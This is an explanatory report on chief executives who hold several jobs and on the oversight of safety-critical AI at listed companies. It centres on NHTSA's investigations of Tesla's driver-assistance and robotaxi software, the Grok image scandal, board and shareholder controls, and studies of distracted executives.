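# Chief executives with several jobs and the oversight of safety-critical AI at listed companies

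## Who answers for product safety at a listed company

Elon Musk is chief executive of two listed companies, the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX also runs the Starlink satellite network and, since it took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has developed the chatbot Grok. Both companies sell AI products that authorities are investigating. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras. The European Commission is investigating Grok, which users of the social network X used in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000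 or more.

Multi-role chief executives, who run one company while holding a leading position in another company or in government, are rare. Forbes' *Some CEOs run multiple companies. Should they?* (2024) names only a few famous cases besides Musk: Steve Jobs at Apple and Pixar, Jack Dorsey at Twitter and Square, and Carlos Ghosn at Renault and Nissan. Fortune (2026) reported that, before SpaceX sold shares to the public, some Tesla investors feared a renewed focus on rockets would draw Musk's time and energy away from cars. Whether that is a safety concern depends on which safety decisions need the chief executive and who else could catch a mistake.

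### Driver assistance and automated driving

A safety-critical AI feature is a product function that relies on machine learning and whose failure can cause death, injury or comparably serious harm. Software that steers a car qualifies. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Grok's image tool also qualifies, although it controls nothing physical, because sexual images of real children are a comparably serious harm.

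For cars, much depends on whether a human is supervising. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla puts FSD (Supervised) in this class, at Level 2 on the SAE scale, and NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) also states that the driver stays fully responsible. An automated driving system drives with no supervising human. Tesla's robotaxis use one, and NHTSA applied that term to them in October 2026 when it took up a petition about speeding near schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). One of these cars, the Cybercab, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over.

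The same flaw therefore has different consequences in the two products. In a driver-assistance system the driver is the backup, so the alert that calls on the driver is a safety part. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so its software has to detect when it cannot see and then bring the car to a safe stop. A manufacturer can still be at fault when the driver is legally responsible. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed its inquiry into Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, NHTSA faulted Tesla for controls too weak to keep drivers attentive and called the resulting misuse foreseeable.

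### A known weakness on its way up the company

Suppose a company has a software update ready and knows it has a weakness, like the one Tesla's FSD has in poor visibility. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed for *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA counts nine incidents, one of them fatal.

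Oversight starts with what engineers pay attention to. A detector for poor visibility typically produces a confidence value, and the car warns the driver when that value crosses a threshold. If engineers make the detector too sensitive, the car warns of fog that is not there or brakes unnecessarily, which annoys drivers and can be dangerous. If they make it too insensitive, the car gives no warning when it cannot see. An update can reduce false alarms but increase missed warnings, and a team that reports only false alarms will record this as an improvement. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for counts of both errors and for the meaning of "regressions", a measure that Tesla uses often in its internal papers. Sometimes engineers get no sign of a problem at all. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from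 identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting.

Safety staff then have to assess how the weakness affects the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA has asked for the reason, and for any study of whether drivers still noticed the alert and took over in time. A warning may go no further than the safety staff because they accept the risk on the ground that the driver is supervising, because they can advise on a release but not hold it back, or because they report to the manager whose launch date is at stake.

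Most updates don't need a decision from the chief executive. The few that do are those where fixing a problem would mean giving up a launch date, a public promise or a basic design, which only the chief executive can do. An engineer can adjust a threshold, for example, but can't decide to put radar back into the car. A warning about such a problem may go unheeded because nobody tells the chief executive, because a summary leaves it out, or because the chief executive hears it and goes ahead anyway.

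Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has demanded the related emails, meeting notes and test records. The title is suggestive, but it does not show who read the document or what they thought of it. When a post on X claimed that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". His reply is evidence that at least one public criticism reached him, but not that his own engineers' analysis did.

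### What a board can do, and who controls it

The chief executive answers to the board of directors, which the shareholders elect. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the pay for the job and approves the largest transactions. It can demand reports, question staff and hire its own experts. The board does much of this work in committees. The audit committee is the most common, and some companies have a safety committee. Directors also have a legal duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a reporting system for serious risks and respond to warnings.

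A board cannot run the company day to day or review each software release. It meets a handful of times a year, its members mostly have other work, and they know largely what management tells them. But it can decide in advance which safety figures it wants to see, and assign someone to report them without first asking the chief executive. Without this arrangement, the board hears about a known weakness only if the person who accepted it chooses to mention it.

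Stock exchanges try to keep some distance between the board and management through independent directors, who are board members with no material tie to the company or its management under the listing rules. The rules cover matters such as recent employment, family relationships and payments from the company. A long friendship with the chief executive, or a profitable investment in one of the chief executive's other ventures, does not automatically disqualify a director. A director can also qualify as independent without understanding machine learning.

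Directors who want to overrule a founder need to survive the next election. Many founders keep control through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than the public gets. If the founder holds all the ten-vote shares, everyone else holds one-vote shares, and the founder owns a fraction *s* of all shares, then the founder has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. A founder who owns one eleventh of the company, about 9%, has half the votes, and one who owns 30% has 81%.

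SpaceX has two classes of shares, one with ten times the votes of the other. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, and the ten-vote class elects a majority of the board by itself. SpaceX is a controlled company because one holder has most of the votes, so the exchange lets it skip some governance rules, such as the requirement for a majority of independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it meant to use such exemptions. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) add that the company has bound itself not to remove Musk as chief executive and chair, while he may choose how much time to spend elsewhere. Tesla has a single class of shares, and Musk's stake is about 20%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).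 Unlike SpaceX's directors, Tesla's directors can therefore dismiss him, whether or not they ever would.

### Regulators and investors

The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, normally steps in after a vehicle is on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab's certification, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on the day the cars began carrying customers. For software already in use, the agency relies heavily on crash reports, which carmakers must submit under a standing order.

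The visibility case shows how slowly a warning can lead to action by this route. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, which Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars.

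The duty to report may have prompted the engineers to act more than the death did. The timing fits, but one pair of dates cannot prove it, and Tesla may have studied the crash for months beforehand. Reports can also come late for mundane reasons. When the agency asked in 2025 about a run of delayed crash reports, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault, according to NHTSA (2025).

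Investors are furthest removed from the engineer, and they learn about a company mainly from its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The annual report contains the audited accounts and describes the business and its main risks. Before a shareholder meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement, which covers board candidates, top executives' pay and the proposals up for a vote. A current report announces certain major events between regular filings, usually within four business days. A prospectus accompanies an offer of shares to the public.

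These filings can still omit a specific weakness. Risk factors, the passages that warn investors of particular dangers, often describe what might happen. SpaceX, for instance, warns of the harm to its business if a product defect "were to arise". Readers learn from this that defects are possible, but not whether engineers have already found any. More pages of risk factors do not help either. Moneywise counted 38 in the SpaceX prospectus, which included a warning that Musk does not give the company his full time. Shareholders who spot a problem can sell their shares, vote against directors or sue, but by then the update has been in the cars for a long time.

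### The attention-based view of the firm

Each person who receives a warning needs time to consider it and a reason to do so. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the management scholar William Ocasio argues more generally that what a company does depends on which issues, and which possible answers, its decision-makers attend to. He builds on Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people can consider only a few consequences and alternatives at once, so organisations shape decisions by directing their members' attention.

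On Ocasio's account, managers act on the few matters in front of them, and those matters depend more on the situation than on the manager's character. The company creates these situations through its rules, budgets and reporting lines, which settle who sits in which meeting, with which papers. To support the claim that situations direct attention, Ocasio cites field experiments in car parks and public parks by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. Littering is very different from boardroom decisions, and Ocasio proposes a model without measuring any chief executive's attention. The model is still in use. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and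 colleagues, 2024), which Ocasio wrote with four others, reviews the research.

The absence of a chief executive with several jobs need not matter if someone else regularly receives the safety data and has the authority to stop a release. Even a chief executive who is at the company every day can miss a safety weakness that never comes up in meetings.

Ocasio defines attention broadly, as noticing a matter, giving it time and interpreting it. By this definition, a chief executive who dismisses a warning as timid engineering has attended to it in a particular way. This breadth makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any bad decision will count as a failure of attention afterwards. Comparing cases requires a narrower term, so executive attention here means the time and thought that a company's top managers give to a matter, as distinct from the decisions they reach about it.

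### Three explanations of a safety failure

If we separate attention from decisions, a failure at the top of a company has three possible explanations. The chief executive may have given safety too little attention, given it close attention but made a bad decision, or had no one able to overrule the decision.

Showing that a chief executive paid too little attention to product safety takes more than a list of their other jobs. Better evidence would be a warning inside the company that needed the chief executive's decision, along with signs that the decision was delayed, such as unanswered messages, cancelled reviews, or a meeting held without the one person who could approve the remedy. The case would be stronger if similar warnings got quick answers in months when the chief executive was around.

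When an executive pays close attention but chooses badly, the evidence is different: detailed instructions, a personal approval, or questions that show a grasp of the risk. Virginia's attorney general alleges something like this about Grok. The state claims that Musk led a decision to win users with sexual content and that the weak safeguards were deliberate, according to the lawsuit quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The SpaceX subsidiary that makes Grok says it acted promptly to tighten protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). No court has decided between these accounts, but if Virginia's is right, more of Musk's time would not have made the product safer.

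The lack of anyone able to overrule the chief executive explains why a bad decision stood, but not why someone made it, so this explanation can apply whether the chief executive was absent or closely involved. Testing it requires finding out whether anyone objected, whether that person had the formal power to stop the release, and whether anyone at the company had ever reversed the chief executive on a safety matter. A record without objections is hard to interpret, because colleagues may have agreed or may have thought it pointless to speak.

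In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter requesting nearly everything an investigator would need. For each software change, the agency asked for the reason, where the change came from, and the related meeting notes and approvals. For each test, it asked what prompted the work, giving a "management directive" as one example. It also asked for each document's authors and editing history. An incomplete answer can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day. However, Tesla may ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so the public may never see the documents that would show who knew of the weakness and who decided to accept it.

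## What studies of absent and distracted executives have measured

Economists study events that take a chief executive away for reasons unrelated to the company's fortunes, and measure what then happens to the company, usually to its profit. They do this because companies don't publish how their chief executives spend the week, and comparing busy executives with less busy ones would prove little. A struggling company may need more of its chief executive's time, and a gifted executive may attract more offers of outside posts.

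### Hospital stays in Denmark

In the best-known study of this kind, *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 with the national patient register, which records how long each chief executive spent in hospital and why. They compared each firm's performance in different years under the same chief executive, so lasting differences between firms or between managers cannot explain the result. They measured profit as operating return on assets, which is earnings before interest and tax divided by total assets.

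A ten-day stay lowered this return by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches, reports that profitability fell by 7% in the year of illness when the chief executive spent five to seven days in hospital, and that return on assets fell by one percentage point for stays of ten days or more. The last figure is twice the ten-day estimate, perhaps partly because it includes much longer stays. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier version of the work, found no significant effect for stays of less than five days.

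A hypothetical firm has assets of $50 million and normally earns 8.6% on them, roughly the average these figures imply, for a yearly profit of $4.3 million. If its chief executive spends ten days in hospital, the return falls to 8.1% and the profit to $4.05 million, a loss of $250,000. The loss per day away from work is less than $25,000, because people stay off work long after they leave hospital. Employees who spend four to six days in hospital are absent for 39 days that year on average, against seven days for those with no stay.

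Bad results might also cause the illness, through stress, but profits did not dip before hospital stays. Bennedsen and colleagues also repeated the test with only those illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and the effect remained. It also remained for the deadliest diseases, where a chief executive is unlikely to wait for a quiet period before seeking treatment.

In the 2020 paper, hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect of the chief executive's. Bennedsen and colleagues call chief executives unique because illness among other senior managers has no similar effect, which could be misread as no effect at all. The chief executive's absence did the most harm in fast-growing firms, family firms and firms with no board. Founder-led technology companies share some of those traits, so they may be more exposed than the average firm.

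However, whether absence is a loss depends on the executive. In *Good and bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied how share prices reacted when chief executives died. They concluded that chief executives are important but that many reduce shareholder value, and that the deaths of old ones tended to add value. More attention from a poor decision-maker does not benefit shareholders, and there is no obvious reason it would make a product safer.

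The Danish firms were also small compared with the companies this report covers, with average sales of about $25 million in the 2012 version, and most were private. Unlike many patients, an executive working at another company can usually take an urgent call, but a second job may last for decades, while illness normally ends. Bereavement is closer to distraction because the executive is often still at work. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), in a working paper also called *Do CEOs Matter?*, found that profit fell after deaths in a chief executive's immediate family. *Employee health and firm performance* (2025) cites later work by Kleindienst and colleagues in which divorce had a similar effect.

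### Chief executives who live far away

Chief executives who run two companies are usually absent because they are working elsewhere, rather than because they are ill. The closest large-scale evidence concerns chief executives who live far from headquarters. In *Remotely Productive*, Duchin and Sosyura searched contracts, shareholder documents and voter registrations at US listed companies from 2000 to 2019. They found 929 chief executives whose round trip to the office exceeded 100 miles. These executives lived 979 miles away on average, and typically flew in for a few days a week and worked remotely the rest of the time. A company's return on assets was 0.7 percentage points lower under a long-distance chief executive than under a local one.

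Companies that let their chief executive work remotely may differ from others, so Duchin and Sosyura also followed executives who moved house while in the job. Company results improved when the executive moved to headquarters and worsened when the executive moved away. A chief executive is also several times more likely to work remotely if moving to headquarters would take the spouse out of her home state, which should not directly affect the company's profit. Duchin and Sosyura therefore used the spouse's home state as an instrumental variable, counting only the part of remote work that it predicts, and again found lower performance. They still describe their results as associations, because an executive's motivation might change at the same time as the address.

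To find out why performance fell, the researchers read 1.5 million reviews of chief executives by employees and managers. Approval fell by 5.9 percentage points when an executive went remote, and reviewers complained of short-term thinking, absenteeism and a boss out of touch with daily operations. Spending on research and development also fell. The drop in performance was larger at companies whose knowledge was concentrated at headquarters. This finding is the most relevant to safety, because an executive who is rarely in the building may miss what the engineers there know. But performance also fell twice as much when the executive lived in a beach home or owned a yacht. Some of the average loss therefore seems to come from leisure, which is not the usual concern about executives who run two companies.

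Diary studies record how chief executives spend their time, which is a more direct measure of attention than distance. Oriana Bandiera and co-authors (2020) logged the working days of 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used an algorithm to sort the executives into two types. "Leaders" spent more time in high-level meetings that brought several functions together, while "managers" met more often with individual people from core functions such as production. Firms run by leaders performed better, but Bandiera and co-authors attributed this to some firms having the wrong type for their needs, not to leaders being better everywhere. The schedule that is best for profit may not be best for safety, since an engineer may find it easier to raise a doubt in a one-to-one meeting than in front of six vice-presidents. A diary that lists who met whom does not show whether the doubt was raised.

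### Directors with trouble elsewhere

Chief executives and other senior executives often sit on other companies' boards. In *Independent executive directors*, Stein and Zhao (2019) examined what happens on those boards when the director's main employer runs into difficulty. They linked independent directors of US listed companies to their employers for 39,099 director-years (one person's service on one board for one year) between 1996 and 2016. They counted a director as distracted when the employer's share return was in the bottom fifth of the sample.

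Distracted directors were about 30% more likely to miss more than a quarter of a year's board meetings, but only about 2.2% of them missed that many. Attendance is also a weak measure of attention, since a director can sit through every meeting without having read the papers.

The effects on the company were larger than one would expect from the attendance figures. With one distracted director on the board, return on assets was 0.35 percentage points lower, the chief executive's pay was 2% higher, and the company was more likely to have to correct its accounts because of irregularities. Boards also became slower to act against a failing chief executive. When a company fell from the top quarter of performers to the bottom quarter, a forced departure became 95% more likely if no director was distracted, but 73% more likely if one was. The effects were generally stronger when the distracted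 director was a chief executive elsewhere. This is relevant to safety because it is evidence that distraction can weaken a board's check on the chief executive, even when the chief executive is fully attentive.

There is a flaw in this method, according to Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*. A director may simply be bad at the job, and then both companies do badly at once without anyone being distracted. Stein and Zhao tried to rule this out, for instance by running the analysis with random shocks in place of real ones. Renjie and Verwijmeren instead used turmoil in whole industries, which no single director could cause. For a director of company *f*, each other directorship at a company *j* gets the weight

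min(1, *V*ⱼ / *V*𝒻),

where *V* is a company's stock-market value. The weight counts only if *j* belongs to a different industry and that industry's share prices are unusually volatile in that quarter. So if the other company is half the size of this one, trouble in its industry adds 0.5 to the director's distraction, and if it is equally large or larger, the trouble adds 1. The formula reflects earlier evidence that directors give more of their time to their more prestigious seats. Averaging over a company's outside directors gives a score for the board. Compared with no distraction, an average level of it went with a 3.3% lower Tobin's Q, a ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets.

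Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, measured distraction using events in directors' own lives, such as serious illness or a major award, as well as crises and takeovers at their other companies. The sample covers large and medium-sized US companies and contains 15,524 firm-years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In a typical year, about a fifth of the independent directors were seriously distracted. Profit and accounting quality both suffered when more directors were distracted, and the results held when Masulis and Zhang excluded business events related to poor performance. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee. If safety oversight works the same way, whether the one director who follows the crash data is distracted matters more than how busy the board is on average.

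It is less clear what managers do when nobody is watching closely. Renjie and Verwijmeren found that they became passive, investing less and making fewer takeovers. When shareholders are distracted, however, companies announce more mergers, with poorer returns, according to research by Kempf and colleagues that Chicago Booth describes. Either behaviour could hurt people, since a passive manager might leave a known defect alone and an adventurous one might release a product too early.

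### Why other studies find that outside posts help

Older research on busy directors mostly counted board seats, and the results conflict. Some of the studies that Stein and Zhao review link busy boards to weaker performance and excessive pay for the chief executive. Others find no harm, and one finds a benefit for companies that have recently gone public. The stock market reacts more favourably when a company appoints another company's chief executive as an independent director than when it appoints someone else. But a later study found this only for the first such director on a board, and found no sign that these directors monitored or advised better.

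Seat counts are hard to interpret because they depend on ability as well as time: capable people get more offers. They also bring contacts and experience, which a young company may need more than their hours. Similarly, Duchin and Sosyura found that long-distance chief executives were more likely than local ones at the same companies to have run a company before, and had larger professional networks. Studies that follow the same person through quiet and busy periods avoid this problem, because the person's ability stays much the same while the demands change. In an interview with the W. P. Carey School of Business for *When asking a busy person can backfire*, Stein said he preferred to read his results as evidence of how much good these directors do when they are not distracted.

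A busy executive can be the best candidate available and still do worse work in a busy month. The studies of distraction measure that decline in work. They don't show whether a board should prefer an exceptional chief executive for half the week or an ordinary one for all of it, which is the choice boards usually face when a founder runs several companies.

### How four chief executives justified two jobs

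Too few people run two large companies for this kind of statistical study. *Multi-CEOs*, by Graf-Vlachy, Hensellek and Haack, therefore compares Steve Jobs, Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey and Carlos Ghosn in depth. It draws on press reports, biographies, company filings and recorded interviews gathered in mid-2019, and examines how each man came to hold two posts and how he made this acceptable to investors.

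All four had run one company for at least three years before taking on the second, and none could easily be removed from the first job. Jobs, Musk and Dorsey were controlling shareholders of their first companies, and Renault, Ghosn's second company, controlled Nissan, his first. The second company could not expect such a person to give up the first job, so its board had to accept a part-time chief executive or look elsewhere. Apple and Twitter both said they were looking elsewhere, hired search firms, and made Jobs and Dorsey interim chief executives. Twitter's search committee announced that it would consider only candidates who could commit full-time, but the board then chose Dorsey, who stayed at Square.

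The four men tended to say in public that nobody should run two companies, but that they had no alternative. Musk called it "a terrible idea" in 2013, when he had been doing it for more than four years. The four also told investors that the work was manageable, citing their timetables and deputies as proof. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues describe these arrangements in some detail.

| Chief executive | Companies | Division of time | Deputies for daily operations |
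|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsey | Twitter and Square | Half a day at each, with offices a block apart | Chief operating officers at both for much of the period |
| Jobs | Apple and Pixar | Monday to Thursday at Apple, Friday at Pixar | Tim Cook at Apple, two senior executives at Pixar |
| Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | In 2013, two weekdays at Tesla and three at SpaceX, plus weekends | Gwynne Shotwell at SpaceX, nobody at Tesla |
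| Ghosn | Renault and Nissan | One week a month with each top team | A chief operating officer at each |

The timetables suggest how a safety decision might be delayed. Ghosn made most of the big decisions at Nissan during his one week a month in Tokyo, so a problem that came up just after he left could wait three weeks unless somebody phoned him. Dorsey could walk between his offices. Musk had a deputy, Shotwell, at SpaceX but none at Tesla, where several analysts and investors had asked for one. Graf-Vlachy told TU Dortmund University, for *How Multi-CEOs Justify Their Role*, that Shotwell "more or less runs SpaceX" for Musk. Such a deputy can make up for a great deal of absence, provided the chief executive lets them stop a launch or a release.

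Symbolic pay was another way to reassure investors. Jobs took a salary of one dollar at Apple, and Musk took one dollar at Tesla, plus share options that could be worth billions. Ghosn drew full pay from both Renault and Nissan because he thought shareholders of a company that paid him nothing would suspect he worked less hard for it.

Investors seem to have been relaxed about the appointments. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues compared the listed companies' share prices with the market in the ten days before and after each appointment and found no consistent movement. With so few appointments, however, they could have detected only a very large effect. None of the four gave them an interview, and much of the evidence consists of statements meant to persuade. The study explains how boards and investors came to accept these arrangements, but it was not designed to test whether the arrangements made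 the companies better or worse run, and it did not examine product safety.

### Pay, recalls and injuries

Some researchers have measured harm to people directly, though more often in connection with chief executives' pay than with their time. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, studied stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The executive can make a lot of money if the share price rises but loses nothing if it falls, because he or she can let the option lapse. Wowak and colleagues suspected that this would make chief executives careless about products.

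*Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a summary by the NC State ERM Initiative, describes a study of food, drink and medical-device companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. The larger the share of options in a chief executive's pay, the more likely the company was to recall a product afterwards, and the more recalls it had. In an interview for Morgenson's column *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (2015), Adam Wowak suggested that options could make chief executives "ignore the downside potential of some of their actions". On this theory, an executive with many options may know all about a risk and choose to take it because somebody else will bear the loss.

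The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, so it may be a poor guide to Tesla, which has paid Musk mainly in options. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure, because a company with many recalls may make dangerous products or may admit faults sooner than its competitors.

*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) examined how long companies took to recall defective products, using thousands of medical recalls from 2002 to 2013. Companies with at least two women on the board recalled life-threatening products almost a month sooner than companies with all-male boards, while having only one woman made no difference. The finding concerns who sits on the board rather than how much time they give it, and companies that appoint several women may differ in other ways. It still suggests that a board's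 make-up can affect how fast a company acts on a dangerous defect, including one in a driver-assistance system.

The closest evidence on attention and physical harm concerns investors. *Institutional shareholder distraction and workplace safety* (Chowdhury, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines periods when large shareholders, such as funds, were busy with extreme price movements in unrelated industries. When investor distraction rose by one standard deviation, the workplace injury rate was higher by about 11% of the average. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to weaker monitoring, which lets managers favour short-term results, and the link was stronger where governance was weak. *Institutional distraction and illegal business practices* (2025) finds that managers' career worries and pay incentives strongly affect whether they break rules while investors are distracted. Pay thus seems to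 give some managers a reason to take advantage of weaker monitoring.

Broad experience, on the other hand, may help. In a thesis, Zhang (2025) found that workplaces were safer at companies whose chief executives had general, transferable skills. Experience in more than one industry could count in favour of an executive with several companies, though people can also gain it by holding one job after another.

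Canadian researchers surveyed 2,714 frontline workers, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations and found that chief executives influenced injuries largely indirectly, according to OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries*. EHS Journal's *New Research* describes how the chief executive sets a priority, for example by paying for maintenance and training, and how the top managers adopt it and pass it on to supervisors. A company could therefore stay safe for some time while its chief executive is busy elsewhere, as long as the managers below still treat safety as a priority. A preference for speed would spread the same way, and a chief executive needs very little time to express one.

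### From ordinary firms to AI products

Most of this research measures profit, market value or attendance at meetings, and none of the studies above measures the safety of an AI product. Neglecting safety can even raise profit for a time. A carmaker that puts off an expensive fix reports higher earnings until the crashes, recalls and lawsuits arrive, so an absent chief executive might appear to do no harm while the danger grows.

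Workplace injuries are a closer comparison to AI failures, but they are common enough to count, and US employers must record them. Serious failures of AI products are rarer, and companies report them unevenly. The software may also change between accidents, which makes it hard to compare months when the chief executive was present with months when he was away. Most companies in these samples have a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, so the averages may not apply to a founder with 80% of the votes.

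A more direct study would compare where an executive was with how safety warnings were handled. An executive's whereabouts are sometimes public. Flight records for 2018 show that Musk's private jet made more than 250 trips, 75 of which ended at the airport nearest to Tesla's headquarters. The dates of the warnings, however, are in company files.

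## Tesla's driver-assistance systems and robotaxis

The dates of Tesla's crashes, recalls and investigations are public, as are those of most of Elon Musk's other commitments. So if having a busy chief executive makes products less safe, the effect should be easier to find at Tesla than at almost any other company. But Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems and also runs driverless taxis, and who is at fault for a failure depends on the product.

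### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis

Autopilot, the older system, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on city streets, where it stops at lights, turns at junctions and changes lanes on its own. Both are driver-assistance systems, so the driver has to supervise them and remains responsible. FSD handles more of the driving than Autopilot, but the driver also has to watch for mistakes in the additional manoeuvres it performs.

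The robotaxis have no such driver. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in Model Y cars with an employee on board to monitor the ride, and added the Cybercab in September 2026. The robotaxis' software was developed from FSD. A month before the Austin launch, NHTSA noted in its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) that Tesla was building its automated driving system on FSD (Supervised) and had already opened a supervised ride-hailing service to some employees. When a robotaxi fails, Tesla has fewer people to share the blame with, because it makes the car, writes the software and runs the service.

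### How Tesla came to recall two million cars

The main complaint about Autopilot is that it lets drivers stop paying attention. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, has examined Tesla crashes since 2016. It recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to places where it could operate safely, and that NHTSA require a better way of keeping drivers attentive (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*). In 2020 the board blamed Tesla, the drivers and lax regulation for two crashes in which cars on Autopilot drove under tractor-trailers.

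NHTSA opened its own investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. By June 2022 it had found 16 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. Tesla checked drivers' attention by requiring a hand on the wheel. Many drivers complied but still did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, they should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds beforehand. General Motors instead used infrared cameras to watch the driver's eyes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher that even a driver who is looking ahead may not be paying attention to the road.

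NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes with an initial allegation of Autopilot use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard in 109 crashes. In 59 of these, the driver would have had at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel about 145 metres. In 82% of the 135 incidents with logs of the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

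These drivers had passed Tesla's attention test, so the test was too weak. NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, which gives drivers less reason to avoid steering.

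In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States (Popular Science, *Tesla's latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*). In its filing Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent the cars new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA then opened a query into whether the new software had solved the problem.

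Tesla had recalled driving software before. In November 2021, it recalled 11,704 cars because an FSD update could set off the emergency brakes unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *Tesla recalls nearly 12,000 U.S. vehicles over software communication error* (2021). CBT News' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles due to NHTSA pressure on self-driving software* reports that a February 2023 recall followed a warning from NHTSA that the test version of FSD could break traffic laws and cause accidents.

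### Open investigations

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust is the furthest along. The agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. NHTSA has counted nine crashes and, in March 2026, was examining six more. Tesla's answers to the agency's July questions were due on 12 August, and no recall is known to have followed.

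In October 2025, NHTSA began a separate investigation of traffic violations, mainly cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes while using FSD. It started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. EVMagz later put the total at 80, including 62 complaints from drivers.

NHTSA is examining whether FSD acts too suddenly for a driver to supervise it. In some of these incidents, cars stopped at a red light and then drove on while it was still red. In others, they moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. A driver who sees the car waiting at a light has no particular reason to hold a foot over the brake. Several of the crashes and complaints involved one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

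Tesla's known replies in this investigation are mostly requests for more time. In January 2026, it told the agency that receiving three large sets of questions in short succession was "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its answers (NHTSA, 2026). A keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated records, and staff still had 8,313 to read, which would take 28 working days at Tesla's rate of about 300 a day. In March, the agency gave Tesla until 13 April to submit another part of its answer (NHTSA, 2026). The workload may be real, but Tesla would presumably not need a keyword search if it routinely labelled its software's traffic violations.

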